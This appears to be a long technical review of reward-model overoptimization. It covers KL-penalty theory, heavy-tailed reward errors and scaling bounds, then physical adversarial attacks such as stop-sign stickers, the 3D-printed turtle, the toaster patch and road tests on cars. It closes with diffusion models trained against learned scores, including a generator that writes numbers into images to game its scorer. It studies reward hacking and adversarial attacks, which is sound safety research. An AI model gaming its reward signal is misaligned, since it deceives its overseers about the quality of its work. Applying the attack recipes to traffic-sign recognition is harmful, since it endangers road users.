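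### Where a KL penalty would settle

Beirami and colleagues give the best possible policy when the KL penalty is β times the divergence. It multiplies the base policy's probability for each response by exp(*r*/β), where *r* is the response's score, and rescales the results so that they add up to one.

This result describes the optimum, where an exploit can be common even if it starts out so improbable that a policy would have almost no chance of sampling it during training. If an exploit scores Δ higher than everything else, its odds grow by a factor of exp(Δ/β), so a one-in-a-billion exploit reaches even odds when Δ/β is 20.7. With a β of 0.1, that takes a lead of 2.1 points. The gibberish that Zhang and colleagues found outscored GPT-5's story by 13.12 points. At the same β, its odds against that story would grow by a factor of about 10^57, and halving β would square that factor.

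Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, measured how hard the optimum is to reach using the coverage coefficient, the largest factor by which the optimum raises any response's probability above its base value. If the optimum turns a one-in-a-billion response into half of all outputs, the coefficient is at least 500 million. They proved that in the worst case, any algorithm that works by sampling from the model must draw about as many samples as the coefficient or exp(*R*/β), whichever is smaller, where *R* is the largest possible reward. Clever exploration can greatly reduce the number of responses that need scoring, but not the number that must be sampled.

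This theorem is about search and covers a simplified class of policies whose log-probabilities are linear in a fixed set of features. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) gives a related bound for methods that only draw responses from the base model and evaluate them. The number of responses these methods need grows with the average of 1/p, where p is the base model's probability of giving the best response.

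The nine-feature exploit avoids the worst case because each feature raises the reward on its own. Foster and colleagues prove a similar result: under extra assumptions, an algorithm that explores a response step by step depends on how well the base policy covers each token, not the whole sequence. A sequence can be extremely improbable even when each token is a reasonable choice given the tokens before it. The policy still needs some way to learn which early tokens are worth keeping, and a reward model that scores only finished responses may not provide one.

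Training often stops well short of the optimum. Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty had much the same effect on the gold reward as stopping the run early. They also found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for a similar rise in score, because each step starts from the policy that the previous step produced. Some of that divergence is unrelated to the reward. A large KL divergence is therefore poor evidence that a policy has searched thoroughly, and a small one doesn't rule out a targeted change in behaviour.

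### How fast the score rises

In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied how training proceeds, focusing on reward variance, which measures how much the reward model's scores differ among the responses a policy is likely to write to a prompt. If all the likely responses score about the same, the gradient is close to zero, even if there is an excellent response that the policy is unlikely to write.

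Their main theorem states that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises this minimum time tenfold. The theorem covers language models that write token by token, but assumes exact gradients and very small steps.

An exploit of probability *p* that scores Δ above an otherwise constant score contributes a variance of Δ²*p*(1 − *p*). The one-in-a-billion exploit, with a lead of one point, contributes 10^−9, while the nine separate features together contribute 0.81. The theorem gives only a minimum time, and the earlier equation shows that the actual wait for the rare exploit can be far longer. A second theorem gives an upper limit for a simplified policy that has a separate parameter for every possible response. Training such a policy can reach a sufficiently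 well-separated response in time inversely proportional to the response's initial probability, which matches the 1/*p* in the equation above.

Neither theorem requires the scores to be accurate. The second also shows that training a policy with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow. It further shows that a reward model that ranks almost every pair of responses wrongly can quickly improve the true reward if it scores one good response far above the rest.

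Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model against seven reward signals, including the gold reward. After one epoch, the rise in the training reward correlated at 0.98 with the initial reward variance. For the first couple of epochs, training on a learned reward model raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward directly, because the learned model's scores were more spread out. With longer training on the learned model, the gold reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell.

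Seven signals is a small sample for a correlation, but tests with public reward models also fit the theory. RM-Gemma-2B produced the highest variance for every policy tested and the largest rise in its own score, but it was inaccurate, so the gold reward did not rise correspondingly. Training therefore moves fastest towards whatever feature most separates the scores of the policy's ordinary responses, and that can easily be a feature the reward model is biased towards, such as length.

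### Rare responses with enormous scores

A KL penalty grows with how often a policy uses an exploit, so a policy that uses one rarely could still gain more reward than it loses to the penalty if the exploit's score were high enough. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, worked out when this is possible. They write the learned reward as true quality plus an error, and ask how quickly extreme values become rare under the base policy. Extreme values become rare at least exponentially fast in a light-tailed distribution, such as the bell curve, and more slowly than any exponential in a heavy-tailed one.

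Suppose the chance that a response from the reference policy scores above *t* is 1/*t*³, which is heavy-tailed. Scores above 1,000 then have a probability of one in a billion and average 1,500. A policy that produces them 1% of the time gains about 15 points on average, with a KL divergence from the reference policy of only 0.15 nats. A policy that instead produces scores above a million once in 100,000 responses gains about as much, with a divergence of 0.0003 nats. With an exponential tail, where the chance of a score above *t* is e^−*t*, both policies would have a divergence of about 10 nats.

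Kwa and colleagues proved this in general. If the learned reward is heavy-tailed, there are policies with an arbitrarily high average reward and a KL divergence from the base policy arbitrarily close to zero. If true quality is light-tailed, such policies are hardly better than the base policy. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

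The theorem shows that these policies exist, but not how training would reach them. In the example, the policies rely on responses with probabilities of one in a billion or less, so the run of 512,000 samples would almost certainly not include any. The paper notes that the outcome depends on how training proceeds, and that a bounded or light-tailed reward prevents the problem.

Another of its theorems gives a more hopeful result. If quality and error are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then the optimal policy's true quality grows without limit as the penalty weakens. The result can fail without independence. In the paper's counterexample, quality follows a bell curve, and the errors are large for average responses but zero for very good and very bad ones. Selecting for an extremely high score then returns average responses, even though the errors are light-tailed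 and have a mean of zero at every level of quality. Kwa and colleagues think this kind of dependence explains the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues saw.

They also measured the tails of two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one built on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with both models, and 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model with Starling. Most of the score distributions looked like bell curves, but Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous.

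Samples of this size reveal little about events much rarer than one in 16,000, so they also used Starling's gradients to search for high-scoring inputs. The best one scored only about 2.6 points above the chat model's average and was extremely improbable. A policy that used it 1% of the time would incur 13.35 nats of KL divergence for an average gain of 0.026 points, which is a tiny gain for so much divergence. This is reasonable evidence that a policy could not benefit from rare, high-scoring inputs to Starling, but the search was short and covered one reward model. Zhang and colleagues' gibberish, which came from a different reward model, had a much larger score advantage.

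### How much true quality the budget can buy

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, a paper from September 2026, add the amount of preference data to the calculation. Let *K* be the KL budget, *M* the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, σ the standard deviation of the gold reward, and *a* the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The average gain in gold reward is then at most

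σ √(2 × the smaller of *K* and ln(1 + 2*aM*)).

The second limit arises because *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* different responses and give no information about the rest. At best, a policy can pick the best relevant response among those 2*M*, and the expected maximum of many draws from a bell curve grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number. With 300,000 comparisons and *a* at 1%, the limit is 8.7 nats. Increasing KL beyond that cannot raise the bound on true quality, but it can still let the policy raise the learned score.

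The proof assumes that gold rewards are independent draws from a bell curve, that the choice of pairs to compare doesn't depend on the rewards, and that the base policy is no more likely to write good responses than bad ones. Independence is a strong assumption because it means that learning one response's reward reveals nothing about the reward of a similar response, whereas real reward models generalise from shared features. Shared features also made the nine-part exploit easy to learn, so the proof's assumptions exclude exploits of that kind. The bound applies to every policy within the budget, however it was trained.

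The experiments used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and learned reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The predicted form, the square root of ln *M*, explained 94.7% to 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain in gold reward. For the smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fitted about equally well.

Aouad and colleagues sampled up to 8,192 responses per prompt from a fixed base policy, then either chose the best one or reweighted them towards the KL-regularized optimum. They did not train a policy with reinforcement learning. Across the 128 test prompts, they sampled about a million responses, so an exploit with a one-in-a-billion chance per response had roughly a 0.1% chance of appearing in the experiment.

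## Adversarial examples made of physical objects

Someone trying to fool an image classifier through a camera has fewer options than a language model, which can write any string of tokens. They can print a picture, put a sticker on a sign or turn an object around. Distance, angle, light, and printer and camera errors then determine which pixels reach the classifier. Researchers have built such attacks since 2016, and the results are a first test of whether a restricted output space prevents an attacker from reaching a classifier's adversarial inputs.

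### Printed photographs

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, tested the simplest case, printed photographs. They used Inception-v3's gradients to alter ImageNet photographs to fool it, but made no allowance for the printer or the camera. They printed the altered photographs on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone held roughly straight on, and gave the cropped results to Inception-v3.

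The table compares one large gradient step, many small steps, and many small steps towards the label that the classifier considered least likely. Each row covers 102 randomly chosen photographs and shows how often the classifier still gave the correct label.

| Attack | Largest change per pixel value (out of 255) | Altered files | Photos of altered prints | Photos of unaltered prints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
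| One step | 16 | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% |
| One step | 4 | 33.3% | 52.9% | 72.5% |
| Many small steps | 16 | 28.4% | 49.0% | 72.9% |
| Many small steps, least likely label | 16 | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% |
| Many small steps, least likely label | 4 | 9.8% | 75.8% | 76.8% |

The least-likely-label attack was the most effective on digital files and the least effective on printed images. Its small steps produce a finely tuned pattern, which printing and photographing tends to spoil. Kurakin and colleagues measured the destruction rate, the share of successful adversarial images that the classifier gets right again in the photograph. With changes of up to 16, the rate was 12.5% for the single-step attack and 72.2% for the least-likely-label attack. The latter rate rose to 87.5% when they used only images that had fooled the classifier with high confidence as files, so for this attack a more extreme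 digital result was, if anything, more fragile.

### The moving camera

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, argued that physical attacks would fail because a car's camera views a sign from many distances as the car approaches. They printed altered stop signs on A4 paper, photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, and ran YOLO, a detector that locates and labels objects, on the photographs. From 0.5 metres, YOLO found 29% of the signs altered in many small steps, compared with 65% of the unaltered ones. From 1.5 metres, it found 27% and 28%, so the alteration had almost no effect at that distance.

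This evidence is weaker than it looks because the detector also missed most of the ordinary signs at 1.5 metres. In a separate test on a sign classifier, a single-step attack worked better from further away. The classifier recognised 47% of the altered signs at 0.5 metres and only 7% at 1.5 metres, compared with 67% and 30% of unaltered signs. Lu and colleagues suggest that the attack's pattern was coarser and so showed up better at a distance. Their attacks did not account for distance, and they left open whether anyone could design a pattern that works from most viewpoints.

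### Expectation over transformation

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, found a way to do it. An ordinary targeted attack looks for an image *x* that maximizes log P(target | x), the log of the probability that the classifier gives to the attacker's chosen label. Their method, expectation over transformation, maximizes

E_t[log P(target | t(x))]

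Here *x* is the attacker's design, such as the colours on the surface of a toy, and *t* is a random transformation that turns the design into the image the classifier receives. The attack proceeds as follows:

1. Choose a distribution of viewing conditions. For physical objects, Athalye and colleagues allowed any rotation, a small range of distances, brightness scaled by anything from half to double, camera noise and random errors in each colour.
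2. Sample a batch of conditions and render the object under each. They used 40 views at a time.
3. For each view, compute how the target's log-probability changes with every pixel, and trace this back to the design. In a simple renderer, each pixel is a weighted sum of surface colours, so t(x) = Mx + b, where *M* records which part of the surface appears where and *b* is the background. The gradient for the surface is then the transpose of *M* times the gradient for the image.
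4. Average the gradients over the batch, change the design a little in that direction, and repeat with new views. A penalty on the average visible difference from the original keeps the object recognisable.

The averaging in the last step works because the viewing conditions don't depend on the design, so the gradient of the average is the average of the gradients. Unlike policy gradient, the method has to differentiate the classifier, because the design is part of the classifier's input.

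Averaging also changes which patterns the attack produces. If brightening one spot raises the target's log-probability at a rate of 3 from the front but lowers it at a rate of 2 from the side, the average is 0.5, so the attack brightens the spot only slightly. A pattern of very thin stripes reverses when the camera shifts by one stripe, so its gradients mostly cancel, while wide stripes hardly change under the same shift.

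Printers can't reproduce every colour, so *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) adds a penalty for unprintable colours, which Mahmood Sharif and colleagues had devised for an earlier attack on face recognition. For each colour in the design, the penalty multiplies together the distances to every colour on a list of printable ones, then adds up the products. A colour on the list contributes zero. Athalye and colleagues instead treated colour error as one more random condition, because their 3D printer's colours varied from one print to the next.

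### Glasses, a turtle, stop signs and a sticker

The 2016 attack on face recognition used glasses. Sharif and colleagues optimized a pattern over a set of photographs of the wearer and confined it to the frames. The review *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) describes how they then printed the pattern, cut it out and fixed it to an ordinary pair. The frames cover few pixels, but the attackers could change those as much as they liked. *Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition* (2020) shows one of the researchers, Lujo Bauer, wearing a pair that made the system identify him as the actress Milla Jovovich. The photographs were taken head-on from a short distance, which made the attack easier, and each pair was made for one face.

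Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle designed to be classified as "rifle" by Inception-v3 and a baseball designed to be classified as "espresso". They took 100 photographs of each object while walking around it. The classifier gave the target label to 82 photographs of the turtle and 59 of the baseball, and the correct label to 2 of the turtle and 10 of the baseball. It recognised unaltered prints of both objects every time.

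A wider range of conditions generally required a larger change to the design. In simulation, the average change per pixel was about 100 times as large for objects seen from any side as for flat pictures under modest rotation and rescaling. The attack also succeeded less often on the objects, at 83.4% compared with 96.4% for the pictures.

Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on real stop signs, aiming to make a classifier report a 45 mph speed limit. They had trained the classifier on 17 kinds of American sign. They first optimized a pattern over the whole sign, with a penalty that favoured changing few places, to find where the classifier was most sensitive. They then designed stickers for those places, using photographs of real signs at different distances and angles as well as simulated changes.

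The classifier mistook the altered stop sign for a speed limit sign at all 15 tested combinations of distance and angle, from 5 to 40 feet away, and in 84.8% of the frames sampled from a moving car. Some margins were thin, such as at 5 feet and 45 degrees, where the classifier gave the speed limit a probability of 0.37 and the stop sign 0.31. A version that looked like graffiti succeeded from only two-thirds of the positions. The sign was also cropped out of each picture by hand, and less exact cropping lowered the main version's success rate to about 70%.

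In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) optimized an undisguised round sticker to make a classifier output "toaster" wherever the sticker appeared. They pasted it into random photographs at random positions, sizes and angles, and optimized its average effect over all of them. When they placed the sticker on a real table with a banana and a notebook, the classifier's label changed from "banana" at 97% confidence to "toaster" at 99%. The sticker worked far better than a picture of an actual toaster. Brown and colleagues think that a classifier that must pick one label learns to identify the most prominent thing in view, and that the sticker is more prominent to the classifier than any real object.

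The glasses were designed for one face, but the sticker needs no knowledge of the scene, which makes it similar to an exploit that works on many prompts. The sticker was less effective on a phone app it was not designed for, where it worked only when it filled much of the picture, though its designers had not limited it to printable colours.

Most of these changes are easy to see, but they don't always have to be. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeated the experiment with printed photographs and changes of 2 to 16 out of 255. Ordinary attacks failed after printing. The successful attack applied the distortions of printing and photography to each image before getting the classifier's prediction, then computed the gradient as if the distortions had left the image unchanged. Essentially the same method broke thermometer encoding. Here it reduced the classifier's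 accuracy to zero in many cases. The resulting images worked poorly as unprinted files, because the attack had tuned them to the distortions.

Attackers therefore make large, visible changes partly because they don't know exactly how the camera will alter their design. A policy that trains with the real camera doesn't have this problem, since every score it receives already includes the camera's effects.

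### Detectors and commercial cars

The stop-sign stickers fooled a classifier that received a cropped picture of the sign. Lu and colleagues soon showed that standard detectors still recognised the signs, according to *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019). But by the end of 2017, some of the same researchers had fooled two detectors with both digital images and physical objects, though they needed large changes (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, 2017).

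Commercial systems are harder to attack because their makers don't publish the models. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claims the first successful physical attack on a commercial classifier, using altered signs that consistently fooled a car's sign recognition in real driving.

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested how general such successes are. They rebuilt three published attacks meant to hide a sign, including the one by Eykholt and colleagues, and designed stickers against two openly available detectors. They then drove four recent car models towards stop signs and speed-limit signs on a rooftop car park at up to 5 mph. Not every car could read both signs, which left 30 combinations of attack, detector, car and sign, each tested three times.

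Attacks failed every time in 28 of the 30 combinations and succeeded every time in the other two, both against the same car's stop-sign recognition. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with the average of 51.6% that the original papers had reported for transfer to unfamiliar models. One of the two successes used the attack by Eykholt and colleagues, which had previously transferred only 18.9% of the time. The low average therefore reflects reliable success against one of the four cars, not a slight vulnerability in all of them.

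Wang and colleagues suggest that the cars' memory explains part of the low rate. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still reacted as if the sign were there. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect it. An attack with a 90% chance of success at each of 20 independent moments has only a 12% chance of hiding the sign throughout. An attack that makes a false sign appear needs to succeed only once, so even a 10% chance at each moment gives it an 88% chance overall. Real video frames are not independent, but hiding a sign is still harder than faking one. Some hiding attacks had reported success rates of 50% to 90%, but these fell to 6.6% or less when the calculation included memory, even though the attacker had full access to the model.

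Memory can't fully explain the road-test results, because the only car without it resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign recognition, while two attacks fooled a car that had it. Differences between the commercial models and the open detectors probably mattered more. The calculation still applies to any objective computed from video. If a classifier marks a task as done after a single positive frame, an exploit needs to work in only one frame.

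### Designed with gradients, then built

Restricting attackers to physical objects made their changes larger in most cases and their success less reliable, but the exploits were still expressible in the sense used earlier. These experiments show much less about whether a policy would find them, because attackers used a classifier's gradients to optimize the turtle, the stop-sign stickers and the toaster patch as files before printing them. People also chose what to print and where to put it. A robot that folds shirts can't print objects, so its output space is narrower still.

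The objective of expectation over transformation carries over almost unchanged, because a policy that trains under varying light and camera angles already maximizes its average score over those conditions. Varying the camera therefore removes exploits that depend on one exact view, but it rewards exploits that work from every angle. It also makes each score noisier, so a search by trial and error needs more samples.

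Many physical attacks described as black-box use gradients from another model. The stickers in the car tests were made this way. Kurakin and colleagues likewise fooled a phone app with printed images designed for a different classifier. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022), a survey, describes attackers who projected light patterns onto faces and fooled three face-recognition systems, one of them commercial, in both white-box and black-box settings. Unless the attackers found the pattern from the system's responses, a black-box result like this doesn't support the claim that trial and error works.

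Some attacks learn without the gradient. *PatchCleanser* (2021), a paper on defences, mentions PatchAttack, which uses reinforcement learning to train a policy that generates adversarial patches without access to the classifier's internals. The policy has far more freedom over the image than a robot arm would.

Searching with real objects is also slow. At one print and photograph a minute, the 11,550 queries that Ilyas and colleagues typically needed would take eight days without a break, and testing each design from several angles would multiply that time. An attacker can instead search in software and print only the result, and a policy can train in a simulator. In both cases, the exploit then has to work on images from a real camera.

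### Changing only the pose

The best evidence that trial and error can work comes from *Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn, Li and colleagues, 2018), which took detailed 3D models of 30 familiar objects, such as a school bus and a fire truck, and changed only their position and rotation. Six numbers describe each pose, three for position and three for rotation. A graphics program rendered each pose against a plain background, and Inception-v3 labelled the picture.

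The classifier was right 83% of the time from ordinary viewpoints, but its median accuracy per object was 3.09% in random poses. That figure exaggerates the weakness, because the random poses included objects far from the camera or at angles nobody would photograph, and Alcorn and colleagues call labelling an arbitrary pose an ill-posed task. But many of the errors were on pictures that a person could recognise easily, and rotating an object about 8 to 10 degrees from a correctly labelled pose could cause an error. Across random poses of the 30 objects, the classifier gave 990 of its 1,000 possible labels.

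They then tried to produce particular wrong labels with three methods, each starting from the best of 300 sampled poses and running for 100 steps. Random search tried new poses and produced the target label in 78% of trials. The second method estimated the gradient as Chen and colleagues did, by nudging each parameter up and down, and succeeded in 92%. The third used gradients from a differentiable renderer and succeeded in only 32%, apparently because those gradients were very noisy. Its result isn't directly comparable with the others because it also used a different renderer.

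The gap between the first two methods is smaller than it looks. The second method described each pose with nine numbers, so each step took 18 renders and a full run took about 1,800, while random search needed about 100. Counting the starting poses, random search reached 78% with roughly a fifth of the queries. The targets were the 50 wrong labels that random search had already produced most often for each object, so the results cover only labels that can be found by chance.

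Random search works well here because there are so few dimensions. In the linear model from earlier, a gradient step was 388 times as effective as a typical random step for a whole image, but only about 2.4 times as effective for six pose parameters. Restricting the output space rules out most adversarial inputs but makes the remaining ones much easier to find without a gradient. The restriction protects a learned objective only if few serious errors remain in the restricted space, and in this experiment confident errors were spread almost evenly over the whole range of poses.

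Other networks also failed on most of the poses that Inception-v3 got wrong with high confidence. Two other ImageNet classifiers got more than 99% of them wrong, and a version of YOLO trained on different photographs got 75.5% wrong. Training one of those classifiers, AlexNet, on the strange poses cut its error rate on random poses of the same 30 objects from 99.67% to 6.7%, but it still got 89.2% wrong on seven new objects from the same categories.

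## Image generators trained against learned scores

An image generator has more freedom than a robot because it outputs pixels directly, but it doesn't set each pixel independently. Nearly everything it produces resembles the pictures in its large training set. Researchers have searched fixed generators for images that fool a classifier. They have also trained generators to raise a learned score, both with and without the scorer's gradient, so the two kinds of training can be roughly compared.

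### Leaving the data manifold

A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels consists of 784 numbers. Almost every choice of those numbers gives static, and only a tiny fraction gives a readable handwritten digit. But slanting a 5, thickening its strokes or lengthening its tail can still leave a plausible 5. The data manifold is the set of realistic images, pictured as a thin curved surface inside the space of all possible images. It has far fewer directions of movement than an image has pixels, so an arbitrary change to the pixels almost always moves the image off the manifold.

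Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, tested whether adversarial images lie on this surface. They built a dataset whose manifold they knew exactly by shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating the letters A to J from 1,000 fonts. They then ran a gradient attack on 1,000 test images and found that the nearest realistic image to each result was almost always the original letter, so the attack had moved nearly straight off the surface. They got the same result with handwritten characters, though they had to approximate that manifold from similar images.

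They reason that a well-trained classifier makes almost no error on the realistic images around the original, so moving along the surface of realistic images hardly changes the error. The gradient is the direction in which the error increases fastest, so it has to lead away from that surface.

Stutz and colleagues also attacked the classifier without leaving the surface. A generator turns a short list of numbers, called a latent code, into an image. Their learned generators used codes of ten numbers. The attack found the latent code of a test image and changed each number by up to 0.3, following the gradient through both the classifier and the generator. For example, it removed the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover. They found these images "significantly harder to obtain" than ordinary adversarial ones.

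The experiments used a separate generator for each class to keep the true label fixed, and any image from the "8" generator was assumed to be an 8. This is weaker evidence of the true label than asking people to label the images, and some of the images were visibly malformed. Some attacked images actually turned into another character when one generator was used for all classes.

Stutz and colleagues then trained classifiers on between 250 and 40,000 images. With more data, test error fell and the attack restricted to the manifold succeeded less often, while the success rate of the pixel attack hardly changed. They conclude that adversarial images on the manifold are ordinary generalisation errors. If this holds for reward models, a policy confined to realistic outputs can't produce most of the inputs that pixel attacks find, and its developers can reduce the remaining errors by collecting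 more data.

### Searching a fixed generator

Reducing these errors doesn't make them hard to find. Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, attacked classifiers that resist small pixel changes. Their generator takes a latent code and an intended label, such as "3". Starting from a random code, the attack follows gradients to improve three things at once:

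- The target classifier should give the wrong label.
- The code should stay near its random starting point, so that different searches find different images.
- A second classifier, trained along with the generator, should still give the intended label.

Five crowd workers then labelled each image or rejected it as unreadable, and the majority vote decided the result. On ordinary handwritten digits, this procedure gave the correct label 99.6% of the time.

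One of the target classifiers had a mathematical guarantee that changes of up to 0.1 per pixel could fool it on at most 5.8% of images. For each digit, Song and colleagues generated 1,000 images that it misclassified, and people assigned 88.8% of them to the intended digit. For a classifier hardened by adversarial training, the figure was 85.2%. The best published pixel attack within that classifier's permitted limit succeeded 10.4% of the time, but this isn't directly comparable, because 88.8% and 85.2% are the shares of fooling images that were valid, not the rates at which a search succeeded. The results don't contradict the guarantee, which covers small changes to existing images, because these images were new.

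Workers shown one of the images next to a real digit picked out the synthetic one about 77% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The images were therefore not perfectly realistic, and some of the classifier's errors may come from small departures from the manifold. Five other classifiers still labelled between 77% and 95% of the images correctly.

The hardened classifier was right on 98.4% of ordinary test images. If generated images are about as difficult, a policy would sample an error about once every 60 images, which is often enough for policy gradient to reinforce. Both latent-space attacks used the classifier's gradient, but they may hardly have needed it because they had so few numbers to search. By the linear estimate used earlier, a gradient step in ten dimensions is worth only about three typical random steps. Stutz and colleagues also mention earlier work that found misclassified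 images by sampling latent codes at random. As with object poses, a smaller search space leaves fewer exploits but makes them easier to find.

### Training the generator with and without the scorer's gradient

The generator's weights stayed fixed in these attacks, but a policy's weights change during training, so its outputs can drift away from realistic images. Researchers can study this in text-to-image models, which they have trained against learned scores with two kinds of update.

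Most of this work uses diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps until they reach a picture that fits the prompt. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, introduced DDPO, which applies policy gradient to these steps. One round works as follows:

1. Generate 256 images in 50 steps each. At every step, the network predicts a slightly cleaner image, and the sampler adds a little fresh Gaussian noise to the prediction.
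2. Score the finished images, then subtract the running average for each prompt and divide by its standard deviation.
3. For every step, compute the change in the weights that would make that step's result more probable. Because the noise is Gaussian, this is the added noise divided by its variance, traced back through the network to the weights.
4. Multiply each image's changes by its normalised score, add them up over the steps, average over the images and update the weights.

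The process has to be divided into steps because nobody can compute the exact probability of a whole image, while the probability of each Gaussian step is easy to compute. The update weights noise patterns by their scores, as the score-only attack by Ilyas and colleagues did. Training a diffusion model this way is therefore closer to that attack than training a chatbot is, although the updates change parameters that all prompts share.

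Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, presented DRaFT, which differentiates the scorer:

1. Generate an image in 50 steps, with no fresh noise after the start.
2. Score it, and compute how a small change in each pixel would change the score.
3. Trace these sensitivities back through the denoising steps to find how each weight affects the score.
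4. Change the weights in the direction that raises the score.

The second step computes the same input gradient that a white-box attacker would use to edit the pixels of one picture. DRaFT instead uses it to edit weights that affect every picture.

Tracing the gradient through all 50 steps worked poorly because the gradients grew too large. Using only the last step was faster and gave higher scores. A related method, ReFL, stops at a random late step and scores a prediction of the finished image. Another, AlignProp, from *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation* (2023), traces the gradient back through a random number of steps, because tracing it through every step made the model collapse.

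This second family can still be used when the scorer's gradient is hidden. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025), a survey, describes LaSRO, which trains a differentiable stand-in for the scorer and follows the stand-in's gradient. Policy-gradient methods also remain in use. *Understanding Sampler Stochasticity in Training Diffusion Models for RLHF* (2025) focuses on DDPO and on GRPO, a policy-gradient method that compares each sample with others for the same prompt.

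### The exploits that each method produced

Black and colleagues' clearest exploit involved LLaVA, a model that describes images in words. For prompts such as "six turtles", the reward measured how closely LLaVA's description of the image matched the prompt. The generator learned to write something like the number into the image instead of drawing the right number of animals. One image had "sixx ttutttas" written above eight turtles. Researchers had described this weakness of image models in 2021 as the typographic attack, but here policy gradient found it using only the scores.

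A person would notice this exploit immediately, and it doesn't require a precise pattern of pixels. It was probably also easy to reach in stages, because image generators of that period often put garbled lettering into pictures, and lettering slightly closer to the right number could already have changed LLaVA's description. Black and colleagues don't report how many queries the exploit took.

Black and colleagues trained one model on four prompts against ImageReward, a scorer based on human preferences, and checked the results with a separate learned predictor of aesthetic quality. For "four wolves in the park", the aesthetic score began to drop within 25,000 queries. Divided evenly among the prompts, that is about 6,250 queries each, the same order of magnitude as the 11,550 that Ilyas and colleagues typically needed for one photograph. Black and colleagues call the overoptimization neither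 severe nor unreasonably fast. A lower aesthetic score also doesn't prove that the pictures matched their prompt less well.

As in the path-finding experiment by Prakash and Buvanesh, training on easier prompts helped with harder ones. The original model never managed to draw "a dolphin riding a bike", but it improved on that prompt by learning from other prompts. In the same run, nearly all the pictures became more like cartoons, which nobody had asked for. Black and colleagues suggest either that cartoons of animals doing human activities are more common than realistic pictures of them, or that LLaVA recognises cartoons more easily. The change would be an exploit only if the second explanation is correct.

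The main failure with DRaFT was a loss of variety. Clark and colleagues used the names of 45 animals as prompts and trained against the same aesthetic predictor, which rates pictures from 1 to 10. The pictures improved at first, but eventually the model produced nearly the same high-scoring image every time. Randomly disabling 95% of the predictor's units during training did not prevent this. Models trained on human-preference scorers kept more variety but sometimes produced elaborate pictures when the prompt asked for a simple drawing.

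Clark and colleagues also used DRaFT to fool a classifier deliberately. They prompted the generator for bears, dogs and mice, and rewarded it when a ResNet-50 classifier labelled the results "cat". The generator covered the animals with cat-like textures and left their shapes mostly unchanged. An attacker who used the same gradient to edit pixels directly could have fooled this kind of classifier with changes too small to see. DRaFT probably produced visible textures because its weight changes have to work for many different images at once. Averaging over camera angles removes finely tuned patterns from physical attacks for a similar reason. But Clark and colleagues judged the pictures by eye, so a faint pixel pattern might also have helped fool the classifier.

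Both methods failed in much the same way when researchers rewarded images that are hard to compress as JPEG files. DDPO's images degenerated into fine-grained noise. DRaFT's images filled with fine texture and lost their content, and one showed an octopus with more than eight arms. DDPO rewarded file size and DRaFT rewarded the error after compression, which are both fixed rules rather than learned scores. But the result shows that either kind of training can push a generator far from realistic images if nothing constrains it.

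### Comparing them on the same scorer

DDPO and DRaFT can be compared most directly on the aesthetic predictor. DDPO reached a score of 7.4 after 50,000 queries, and Clark and colleagues report that DRaFT maximized the score more than 200 times faster. At that ratio, DRaFT would need at most about 250 queries to reach 7.4. The DDPO figure comes from a rerun by the DDPO team, who had found a bug in their original scorer.

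The settings that the two groups published differ in several ways besides the use of the gradient:

| | DDPO | DRaFT, small runs |
|---|---|---|
| Information from the scorer | one number per image | effect of every pixel on the score |
| Weights trained | whole denoising network | small matrices added to it |
| Learning rate | 0.00001 | 0.0004 |
| Images per round | 256 | 4 |
| Fresh noise at each step | yes | no |
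| Images shown | last checkpoint before visible decline | training continued to collapse |

The added LoRA matrices account for much of the difference in learning rate. When Black and colleagues used them in the ImageReward experiment, they had to raise their rate to 0.0003. The choice of checkpoint matters more for judging exploits. Black and colleagues picked theirs by hand, so their main pictures leave out the late stage of training in which Clark and colleagues saw the collapse. DDPO appeared to produce an artistic style and DRaFT identical pictures, but this could only reflect how far each group trained.

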